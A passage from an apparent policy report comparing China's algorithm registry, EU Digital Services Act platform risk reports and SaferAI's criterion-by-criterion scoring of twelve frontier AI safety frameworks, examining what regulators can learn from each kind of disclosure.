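Douyin would therefore have to address diversity in its self-assessment. It might give the figure missing from its public text, or it might repeat that text, since a template fixes the subjects a company must cover but not how precisely. The details may also have changed since the manual came out. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* cites people familiar with the process who said the procedures are poorly formalised and keep changing.

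The British government publishes far more of its own register, which Pi and colleagues compared with China's. The British register covers algorithms used by public bodies, and its online records include the whole form, with details of datasets, model performance, risks and safeguards. One record describes a tool that two police forces planned to use to grade the risk of further domestic abuse, and lists 46 risk factors that the tool considers. The police promised to add an impact assessment before using the tool. By 2025 they had not updated the record, and Pi and colleagues learned from another source that the forces had put the tool on hold.

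### What thousands of entries show together

Entries that are useless individually can still be informative when counted. Pi and colleagues read the rules and manuals for both countries' registers and analysed the published entries, but did not assess whether either register works. Of the 5,822 algorithms on China's register in November 2025, 67.3 per cent belonged to companies offering generative AI to the public and another 20 per cent to companies supplying the technology behind such services. The other five categories, including the recommendation algorithms for which the CAC built the register, accounted for about 740 entries.

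Of the 3,787 organisations on the register, 76 per cent had a single entry. The five with the most entries were Tencent (33), ByteDance (23), Baidu (19), SenseTime (16) and Xiaobing (14), which together held less than 2 per cent of all entries. Pi and colleagues infer that most participants are small, which is probably true, but the figures exaggerate this because subsidiaries file under their own names. Alibaba is not among those five, but Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, which grouped subsidiaries together, found 66 generative AI entries for it in April 2025, more than for any other company.

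Trivium China's work also shows how much outsiders have to add to make the entries informative. It collected 3,739 entries for generative AI from the CAC's files, used DeepSeek's model to sort the tools by industry, and then checked a sample of 500. It also searched other government databases to find out which companies had ties to the state, and found that about 22 per cent did. The names of 971 entries included "large model", but Trivium suspected that most of these were lightly adapted copies of existing models such as DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. A regulator would want to know which entries were copies, since a flaw in the original model could affect all of them, but the public entry has no field for this.

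The CAC's newest figures are for large-model filings, which it counts separately. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the procedure, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's November 2026 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the number at 1,245 by 31 October. Apps that call a model someone else has already filed go through a lighter procedure, registration with a local office. The number of registered apps rose from 435 to 955 over the same ten months.

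**Most model updates don't appear in these lists.** *China's AI Landscape*, by Qian, analysed more than 6,000 generative AI records up to November 2025, combining the large-model list with the synthetic content filings and leaving out recommendation algorithms. The records list model families rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 shares a single entry, "DeepSeek", with its later reasoning model R1, which Chinese companies rushed to adopt after its release in January 2025. The many versions that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released in 2025 appear only as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The synthetic content filings were meant to track updates, but only a few developers refiled, between 2022 and 2023.

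The November 2026 notice fits this finding. In September and October, the CAC added 133 services to the large-model list and recorded a change to only one service's filing. Companies must report changes, so either they are not reporting new versions, or officials receive the reports and do not publish them, or the CAC does not treat a new version as a change. The public record is out of date in all three cases, but the regulator is worse informed only if companies don't report new versions, whether or not they are required to. California avoids some of this uncertainty by requiring a new model report when a model is substantially modified.

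Local subsidies also distort the counts. Qian found that dozens of cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for a filing, five to fifty times the 2022 provisions' maximum fine for failing to file. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens (pieces of text). Five provinces, including those with the most generous cities, account for over 80 per cent of the models. These provinces also have most of the talent and money, so subsidies cannot explain the whole pattern, but Qian warns that some companies may have filed where the reward was highest. The payments encourage companies to file more often without giving them an obvious reason to make their filings more informative.

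### The principles that platforms published in 2025

Chinese platforms published more about their algorithms in 2025. TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) describes a website that Douyin opened in March to explain how its recommendation system predicts what users will do. In May, the CAC announced the results of a national campaign against problems with platform algorithms. The campaign aimed partly at transparency, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced measures following special action*.

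In August, Beijing's municipal internet regulator, rather than the national CAC, ordered platforms to publish the rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) lists the first six to comply: Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and Didi. The regulator displays their disclosures on its account on the messaging app WeChat. The required subjects are close to the headings in the 2022 summaries, so a company could comply with text much like what it had already filed.

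Douyin disclosed more on its own website. Huanqiu's *抖音上线"算法体验"小程序 平台首次发布可交互的算法科普演示* describes an interactive demonstration of how the app picks from the more than 100 million posts it receives each day. First, a "two-tower" model represents the user and each video as lists of numbers and looks for videos whose numbers match the user's. A Wide & Deep model then scores and ranks those videos. An "interest clock" adjusts the results to the time of day, and visitors can drag a slider to add random variation and see the list become more diverse.

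This is more specific than the filing, which mentions only a deep learning model. But both designs have been standard in published research for years, and an engineer would have guessed them. The demonstration also uses an imaginary user, so visitors can see what the slider does but not where Douyin has set it for real people. That figure was also missing in 2022.

The most useful statements of 2025 described changes to products. According to Wang's *平台算法从"黑箱"走向透明*, the food delivery company Meituan promised to phase out pay deductions for late deliveries by the end of the year. No one could have inferred this from how delivery algorithms work. Any courier could check the promise against a payslip, and a labour official could act if the deductions continued. Weibo promised labels explaining why a topic was on its hot-search list, which any user can look for.

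The filings probably did little to bring about the algorithm changes at Douyin and the shopping app Xiaohongshu. *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down on Info Bubbles* (Dou, 2025) presents the changes as a response to the CAC's crackdown on feeds that narrow what people see. In that crackdown, officials named a specific problem and pressed the companies to fix it, whereas the filings collect a general description of every algorithm.

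### The register as a map for officials

Sheehan and Du criticized the summaries but still saw a use for the register. Before it existed, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". Even a skeletal list of influential algorithms can show them what information they lack and give them a structure for further demands. Sheehan and Du compare this with China's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which outsiders often called futile. The government learned how the technology and the industry worked, and gradually tightened its control.

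Events since 2022 support them in part. After extending the register to generative AI, the CAC added the duty to label AI-generated content to the same procedure in 2025. In December 2025 it proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities that also require filing. By autumn 2026 it was counting these services separately in its notices, along with models that run on phones. Apps must also display the name and filing number of the model they use. This is modestly useful for regulators' decisions, because an official who receives a complaint about an app can trace the model behind it and the company responsible.

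A form asking only for the company's name, the product, the underlying model and a contact person would produce nearly the same map, though. The map also has gaps because, as Qian notes, the register excludes models that companies use internally, military research and services sold only abroad. Making thousands of companies write a security self-assessment is justified only if officials learn enough from the assessments, or companies learn enough by writing them.

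The public summaries are poor evidence of what companies tell the CAC in their confidential self-assessments. Companies write the summaries for competitors and customers as well as officials, so they have good reason to leave out details they might give the CAC in confidence. Weibo could have published the same vague formula whether its self-assessment explained the coefficient in full or contained 20 pages of assurances. A more detailed summary would not have proved that the confidential file was candid, either.

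A 2021 official policy document states that regulators should use the filing process to find violations and punish them severely. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify the technical material or whether they have the capacity to. The published lists contain only filings that the CAC has accepted, so people outside the process cannot count how many it refused or sent back for correction, or see what officials objected to.

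## What readers found in the EU platform risk reports

The EU's risk reports give outsiders far more to read than China's public summaries. Researchers and campaign groups who read the reports published late in 2024, 2025 and 2026 found long descriptions of policies and tools, but very little evidence that these work. By 2026 the reports covered more risks but still showed little sign of better evidence.

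Some of the reports published in the first round, in November 2024, were already a platform's second, according to *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a study by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy. Readers of that round were therefore comparing reports that covered different years, such as X's and TikTok's for 2023 with Meta's for 2024.

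### From inherent risk to residual risk

Watolla (2026) explains in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* that social media platforms typically rate each risk twice. The inherent risk is the severity and probability of a harm before the platform does anything about it. The residual risk is what remains after the platform has taken measures to reduce it.

In its 2024 report, Pinterest scored illegal content at 2 for probability on a four-point scale ("possible") and 3 for severity ("significant"), which made the inherent risk medium. It then judged its controls effective enough to make the residual risk low.

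The last step matters most, but readers can check little of it. For example, in its 2024 report, Meta rated the risk of child sexual abuse material on Facebook at tier 5 before its measures and tier 2 after them. Few people would dispute the tier 5 rating, although Meta's table does not score severity and probability separately.

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) points out that Meta does not publish figures for how many people a risk reached, although its method takes them into account. Meta then describes its measures against the risk but gives no measurement of what they achieved, and rates the risk three tiers lower.

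Suppose the material would have had a million views without measures. Measures that stopped 90 per cent of them would leave 100,000 views, and measures that stopped 99.9 per cent would leave 1,000. A regulator would respond very differently to these two results, but a reader of the entry cannot tell which is closer to the truth, or whether either would count as tier 2.

Watolla's figures for Facebook and Instagram also show how much information the second rating removes.

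| Risk | Facebook, inherent | Facebook, residual | Instagram, inherent | Instagram, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On Facebook, all three risks end at tier 2, so an official could not use the residual ratings to decide which to investigate first. The last row is more useful because an official could ask why Meta's measures against infringement lowered the rating on Instagram but not on Facebook.

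Comparing companies is harder still. For severity, Snapchat uses three levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X five, while Google uses no scale. Companies also number their tiers in different directions. Tier 1 is a lower risk than tier 2 at Instagram but the top priority at TikTok, according to *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025). TikTok described the impact of risks to elections and civic discourse as only moderate, yet put them in tier 1 even after taking its existing measures into account.

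### Policies and tools without results

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the first round of risk reports and audits. It looked at whether platforms considered the effects of their own design, and at the data, metrics and methods they used to reach their conclusions. It found few specific figures, little consistency between platforms, and no new information about the risks or how well the measures against them worked.

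The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign organisations, read the reports on Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. It looked for useful practices, attention to design, claims that outsiders could verify, and serious consultation with outside groups. It concluded that the claims about measures were "not verifiable" and that the vast majority of the data was already public.

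Tools for limiting screen time are a good example. YouTube's report was the most candid of the six because it named the risk that the service "stimulates behavioural addictions in children". It listed break reminders, bedtime reminders and switching off autoplay for supervised accounts, but did not explain how YouTube had judged whether they helped. Facebook's 95-page report used the phrase "problematic use" once, as context for a measure. Instagram's report mentioned time management tools, but readers had to follow a link to another website and search there to learn that one of them was a daily time limit.

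The coalition's verdict is too broad, because anyone with a supervised account can check whether YouTube switches autoplay off. Outsiders can often verify that a measure exists, but not how much difference it makes. Even YouTube's admission is of some use to a regulator, because the company could hardly claim later that it had not foreseen the risk.

Some measures did not match the risks they were meant to address. X wrote that heavy use of social media may increase depression, anxiety and social isolation, and then cited its ban on promoting suicide or self-harm. That ban might reduce harmful posts, but it would do almost nothing about heavy use, and a reader can see this mismatch without inside data.

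Reich and Calabrese examined how the same six services' reports treated elections and civic discourse, meaning public debate on political and social questions. Facebook divided its risks into 19 problem areas and 122 risks, which suggests a lot of work, but the descriptions were often vague. One measure was civil rights training for "the majority of full-time employees", which could mean 51 per cent or 99 per cent. Meta also did not show that the training had changed any decision.

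In *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, Broughton Micova (2024) applied a more precise test to terrorist content, using benchmarks she had developed for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. She looked for evidence of whether platforms worked with one another, how they handled borderline content, and how far they relied on outside companies. She also looked for targets for preventing people from seeing terrorist content and for protecting lawful speech from removal.

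Broughton Micova found some evidence of cooperation, and some platforms acknowledged in their reports that they used outside suppliers of moderation and intelligence. But none of this showed how much the platforms depended on shared databases of hashes, the digital fingerprints used to recognise known images and videos. A regulator would want to know this because a gap in a shared database could leave many platforms exposed at once. She also could not tell whether the platforms had set targets for protecting fundamental rights. She called the reports "compliance documents" and expected them to be most useful for helping researchers decide what data to request.

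The reports have also proved useful when they described a protection clearly enough for outsiders to notice that the company later weakened it. X had listed its block function among its protections against gender-based violence. In 2024 it began to let blocked accounts see a user's public posts, though not reply to them. The coalition compared the change with X's report and argued that X should either restore the protection or show what assessment had justified removing it. It made a similar argument about Meta, which loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025 after describing strong policies against the abuse of women.

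### Platform design as a source of risk

Article 34 requires platforms to assess how their own systems contribute to each risk, but nearly every reader found that the companies wrote mostly about what users do. Google concluded that "highly motivated bad actors" remained a cause of concern, and X warned that such people "may stay a step ahead". According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Snap spent seven pages on physical and mental well-being without considering whether disappearing messages, its map of friends' locations or its recommendations of adults to minors might add to the risk.

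The companies' measures suggest they know that platform design affects risk. Meta wrote that it limits how much shares and comments influence how widely posts about sensitive topics spread, to reduce exposure to problematic content. If that reduces a risk, then giving shares and comments their usual influence presumably increases it, but Meta did not examine that risk.

TikTok stated that it addresses the danger of "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows a user more and more of the same distressing material, by diversifying what younger users see. It gave no figure for how much variety users get, and neither did Douyin in describing its feed in China. Isola (2026) reported in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission preliminarily found in November 2026 that TikTok had not adequately assessed this risk.

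X's report shows why it helps when the underlying evidence is public. In 2021, researchers at Twitter, as X was then called, found that its algorithm amplified political posts compared with a chronological feed, and amplified the political right more than the left. X cited this study as evidence that the effect of a recommendation algorithm is hard to establish. The DSA requires platforms to assess how their systems contribute to risks, and the measured difference bears directly on that, though X has a point that measuring amplification does not explain it. The coalition could object to X's use of the study only because Twitter had published it.

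Some online shops have been more open about design risks than the big social networks. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators coordinate their work on the DSA, quotes several examples from the 2025 reports. The fashion retailer Zalando described a feedback loop in which personalised recommendations may repeatedly show users the same beauty standards and harm their mental well-being. Shein named unlimited scrolling as a feature that could encourage compulsive spending. Both passages identify something the company could change, though neither includes a measurement.

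### The platforms' reasons for saying little

The platforms had no official template for the first round, and Reich and Calabrese accept that this made some of the variation understandable. They suggest that the freedom may have brought up issues a rigid form would have missed. The lack of a template is a weaker excuse for leaving out results, since a company does not need one to report how many people use a screen-time limit.

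According to the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, the platforms also argued that the data was sensitive, because it might contain trade secrets or help abusers, and that the DSA does not explicitly require them to support their claims with additional data.

The first argument is strong for some facts, such as the exact signals that expose a child abuser, because publishing them would help abusers avoid detection. Publishing the total number of views that illegal material received would not help them, and this is the kind of missing figure that readers most wanted. The coalition also suggests compromises for commercial secrets. For example, a platform could publish which quarter of the range each ranking signal's weight falls in and give the exact weight only to its auditor.

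The legal argument is harder to dismiss. Article 35 requires measures to be effective, which is not the same as requiring platforms to publish proof that they are. The coalition replied mainly that the DSA is meant to create trust and that trust requires proof. That is a good reason to publish more, but a platform's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the law does not require it.

The Commission may also know more than the public does, because it receives the unredacted reports and can request the supporting documents. Reich and Calabrese understood that the public versions were "very close" to what the Commission had received, but they did not explain how they knew. They also noted that X's report included numerical data that watchdogs could not see, so the difference was probably larger for X than for some other platforms. If the two versions are nearly the same, officials who want evidence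 of effectiveness must ask for it separately, which Reich and Calabrese think defeats the purpose of the reports.

Outside readers can therefore show that a published claim lacks support, that a measure does not match the risk it is meant to address, or that two reports are almost identical, as Facebook's and Instagram's were. Even then, the company may have done the analysis without publishing it, the Commission may have seen it, and the measure may work.

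Most of these readers belong to advocacy groups that want platforms to disclose more and change more. This affects some findings more than others. When Reich and Calabrese called TikTok's coverage of elections narrow, they were partly comparing it with a list of six election risks from their own organisations' earlier work, and TikTok might reasonably have chosen a different list. The finding that results are missing from the reports depends much less on the reader's politics, because anyone can check it. Academic readers who were not campaigning, such as Broughton Micova, also found that results were missing.

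### Whether the reports improved

Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy, which had also published Reich and Calabrese's analysis, returned to the subject when the second round came out in November 2025. *From First to Second Iteration* rates the reports of five companies, now including LinkedIn, on their treatment of civic discourse and elections. It uses four benchmarks:

- **Design:** whether the company examines its own ranking, recommendations and payments to creators as causes of harm.
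- **Breadth:** whether it considers more than disinformation at election time, including polarisation and the silencing of minority voices.
- **Effectiveness:** whether it gives starting figures, measured results and reasons for choosing one measure over another.
- **Governance:** whether it describes the staff responsible and shows that outside advice changed anything.

The scale runs from 1 (very weak) through 3 (limited) to 5 (very strong).

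| Company | Design | Breadth | Effectiveness | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| LinkedIn | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| TikTok | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

None of the twenty ratings is above 3, and effectiveness has the lowest marks. The study lists the questions behind each benchmark but does not explain how it converts the answers into a rating, so a one-point difference between two companies means little. The consistently low marks for effectiveness are more convincing because they match what other readers found in the first round.

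The two organisations concluded that the second round showed no substantive progress. This comparison is rougher than the table might suggest, because they did not score the first round on this scale and judged only in retrospect that it had done badly on all four benchmarks.

Their notes on individual companies do record some small improvements. TikTok described its recommendation system more clearly and acknowledged the risk of rapid amplification, but disclosed no negative findings or empirical study. X acknowledged more plainly than its competitors that people may stay silent out of fear or see only one side of a debate. LinkedIn considered whether its design could worsen harm, then largely concluded that its professional focus kept the risk low. Facebook's and Instagram's reports were still nearly identical.

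The third round of reports is still coming out. Scott and Jahangir (2026) published an early reading, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, on the website Tech Policy Press on 1 December. They built a searchable library that an AI assistant can query, and looked for themes across companies and years. The search matches exact words, so it can miss passages that use different terms. It is also better for finding whether a report covers a subject than for judging how well the report covers it.

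The reports covered more risks than they had a year earlier. The Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now compare their practices with them. Snapchat added the risks that children under 13 get access to the app and that criminals recruit children. Most companies had treated generative AI as an emerging threat the year before, but it now appeared under many kinds of harm. Google added the risks that people turn to AI when thinking about suicide and that they form unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

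The quality of these additions varied. Meta said it had "fully integrated" the guidelines on minors, but an official can learn almost nothing from that about what changed. X acknowledged that AI makes sexual images of real people cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made elsewhere, even though it was under investigation over images made by its own chatbot, Grok.

TikTok reported that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70 per cent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform. Without that total, a regulator could not use the figure to judge the labelling system. TikTok would have labelled about 95 per cent of such videos if there were 80 million of them, but about 25 per cent if there were 300 million.

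Pornhub's report was more useful, although EU officials did not welcome its message. The company again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor rejected the argument. Officials can check the refusal by visiting the site and decide whether to act on it.

The guidelines on minors suggest that companies will cover a subject when the Commission spells out what it expects, but getting them to provide evidence appears to be harder. The Commission had issued detailed guidelines on elections in 2024, and the second-round reports still contained no measured results on elections.

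### What regulators drew from the reports

The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks, along with best practices for reducing them. In the first report, published on 18 November 2025, the Board declined to call any measure a best practice, or even necessarily a good one, and did not assess whether any platform had complied with the law. Poland's regulator, UKE, nonetheless described the report as presenting "a set of effective measures" in *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025).

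Watolla, writing for the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, compared this first report with the social media platforms' first two rounds of risk reports. She argues that the Board mostly summarised what platforms and campaigners had already published. Its chapter on risks follows the four groups in Article 34, in order, without showing which risks are most common or how they differ between countries. The Board rarely identifies which platform reported a risk, and it lists measures without judging whether they are reasonable, proportionate or effective, the three tests in Article 35.

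One of Watolla's criticisms seems to rest on a misreading. She argues that the Board covered only harms that had already happened, and quotes its statement that it "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". This awkward wording appears to mean that the Board was describing possible harms rather than recording actual ones. Her other criticisms do not depend on this point.

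*From First to Second Iteration* also warns that the Board's caution may lead platforms to take the lack of any standard as a sign that regulators will be patient, and to conclude that small procedural improvements are enough.

The European Board for Digital Services adopted its second report on 1 July 2026, using the published versions of risk reports from 25 services. The report now groups measures by type of service, so that a marketplace can find those relevant to marketplaces. It also quotes many individual risk reports, some more useful than others. Booking.com recognised that people might use its site to promote illegal products, a risk any official would already have expected. Temu acknowledged that some sellers outside the EU may not know European product safety rules and, without training, might list unsafe goods. A regulator could at least ask how many sellers had received training.

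The Board still named no best practices. It warned that platforms may adopt a measure widely because it is cheap or easy, and that a measure in a risk report may not work in practice. It gave the example of screen-time tools, which readers of the first round of reports had found listed without results. The Board wrote that future editions will draw on the Commission's enforcement actions and evidence from outside groups to identify which practices work best.

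## How frontier safety frameworks score when assessed criterion by criterion

The EU's risk reports describe services that people already use, whereas a safety framework mostly describes what a developer will do about models it has not built yet. A framework therefore contains few results a reader could check. Readers can instead assess how firm the developer's commitments are and whether anyone could tell later if it broke them.

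### What a safety framework contains

The core of a framework is an if-then rule with four parts. The developer names the kinds of catastrophe it is worried about (its risk domains). For each, it describes the ability that would make a model dangerous (a capability threshold), the safeguards it will put in place once a model has that ability, and who decides whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developers also set out when they will test models, how they will oversee their own compliance and how they will update the policy.

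Most developers cover two to four risk domains. The usual ones are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, shows how the rule works. A model crosses the threshold that Anthropic calls CBRN-3 if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Under the versions of the policy in force until February 2026, crossing it triggered a set of protections called ASL-3, which made the model's weights harder to steal and its dangerous knowledge harder to extract. Anthropic (2026), in its public history of the policy, describes four layers that it planned against extraction:

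- vetting of customers who need looser safeguards;
- classifiers that screen requests and answers as the model produces them;
- slower and more detailed monitoring of conversations afterwards;
- rapid repair when someone finds a way around the other layers.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic promised to pause.

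Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 for a new model that it had not shown to need them. This was cautious, but it avoided the hard question of when a model "significantly" helps someone build a weapon, a term nobody had defined. If novices in a trial completed 20 per cent of the steps towards a weapon without the model and 30 per cent with it, officials could disagree about whether this help was significant, and the policy would not settle the matter. The required safeguards are fairly specific, and outsiders can test some of them by sending the model dangerous requests, but the condition that triggers them is much vaguer.

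### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one as promised at the Seoul summit. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had made the same promise but had not published a framework.

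They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Identification:** how the company finds risks, including ones nobody has named yet, and works out how they could lead to harm.
- **Analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and how it turns that into measurable thresholds.
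- **Treatment:** its safeguards, and its checks on whether they keep working.
- **Governance:** who decides, who can object, and who audits.

Each criterion has a checklist and a weight. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it does not mention, 25 per cent for partial treatment with few details, 50 per cent for decent treatment with important gaps, 75 per cent for substantial detail, and 100 per cent for the highest possible standard. Raters can also give 10 or 90 per cent. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

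One researcher did the initial scoring for identification, analysis and treatment, and another did it for governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. The study gives the passage each score is based on, the reasoning, and a suggestion for improvement, so a company or official who disagrees can find the exact point of disagreement.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
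|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
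| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing text on every criterion. Two real criteria from the governance group show how it works. Anthropic has an executive in charge of risk but no standing committee to advise its leaders, and OpenAI has the reverse. If the two criteria counted equally, the calculation would be:

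| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Advisory committee | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Average | 42.5% | 45% | 82.5% |

Both companies score below 50 per cent, but a company with both features would score 82.5 per cent. The same method gives 54 per cent across all 65 criteria and all twelve companies, which is three times the median.

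The ceiling matters to regulators because it separates two reasons for a low score. In governance it is 75 per cent, so good practices exist but most companies have not adopted them. In analysis and evaluation it is only 39 per cent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. A legislature could require internal audits now, but it would have more trouble requiring calculations for which there is no known method.

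### What a regulator could hold a company to

A risk tolerance is the most risk that a company will accept. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a chance below 1 per cent per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. None of the twelve companies published a tolerance of this kind. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say how likely such harm could be before it would hold a model back. If OpenAI's staff put the chance of severe harm at one in a thousand, a regulator could not tell from the framework whether launching the model would comply.

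No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. OpenAI did give a partly numerical capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for numerical thresholds.

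Companies wrote more precisely about procedure. Naver promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance rose sixfold, and Microsoft promised to re-evaluate at least every six months. An auditor could check both promises against the dates of the evaluations. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether a model may go ahead. A regulator could therefore often find out whether a company had followed its process, but not whether the process had kept the risk low.

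The commitment that would matter most in a crisis is to halt development if safeguards fall short. Four companies shared the top score of 50 per cent on this criterion, and each qualified its commitment. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which arguably excludes a second model with the same dangerous ability. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already released a similarly dangerous model without them.

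The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended clauses of this kind, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage while less careful ones continue. That is a fair worry for a company, but for a regulator, these clauses make one company's compliance depend on facts about its competitors' models. They also mean that each company that lowers its standards gives the others a reason to do the same.

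The companies promised little outside checking. All twelve scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Only OpenAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, described any process for outsiders to verify safeguards against misuse, and both made it optional. G42 promised yearly external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked.

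Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, because it placed its framework under its existing independent audit function. Any large listed company already has such a function for its accounts, so this would be one of the easier gaps to close.

### Promises that became weaker between versions

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed itself to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August, it wrote only that it "may" notify them, and the commitment to outside testing had gone. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the ones for cyberattacks.

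Google DeepMind's earlier framework defined one dangerous level of AI research ability as substantially accelerating progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version kept "substantially accelerating" but compared it with "historical rates" and dropped the doubling. Under the earlier version, an official could have asked for the measured rate and checked whether it had doubled. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so readers could no longer tell who would make the decision.

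Neither company published a log explaining these changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether a change corrected a mistake or weakened a commitment. Some changes may have been sensible, since a first attempt at a threshold can easily be wrong, and the companies' internal practice may not have changed. Google DeepMind's framework was also the only one of the twelve to cover all four usual risk domains. Both revisions came before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, though the bill was already well advanced, so fear of its fines is at most a partial explanation.

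### How much weight the scores can bear

Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company does 18 per cent of what safety requires. Airlines and nuclear plants developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and they can estimate failure rates from long experience with similar equipment. AI developers have no such record, so their low marks for failing to quantify risk partly reflect how new the field is. The comparison with the peer ceiling is more robust because it measures companies against text that another AI company has already published.

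The ceiling takes the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so it also includes the raters' most generous errors. Some of the highest-scoring text may also be easy to publish because it requires little of the company. Companies outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

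SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which it rated third overall, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. The study discloses this, and its published reasoning lets readers check the marks, but raters who helped choose a framework's contents will tend to find what they were looking for in it. Without G42, the best score for a management risk committee would fall from 90 to 25 per cent, and for external audit from 90 to 75 per cent.

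The raters also had to judge, for instance, whether a passage was "partially" or "moderately" detailed. They discussed the scores until few disagreements remained, so the final figures do not show how much independent readers would have disagreed. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one from 25 to 50 per cent would change the overall score by about 0.4 points. Three such changes could reverse Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, or Meta's over Google DeepMind, but would still leave Cohere far from the top.

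The scores measure what companies write in their frameworks, which may differ from what they do. A company could score well for setting a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit and then choosing a weak auditor. A company with strong internal controls but a two-page framework would score badly. Companies also do not always keep their promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the model report it had committed to publish. Measuring the text is still the right way to assess what regulators learn from these documents, because the text is what companies give them.

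### Why other ratings put the companies in a different order

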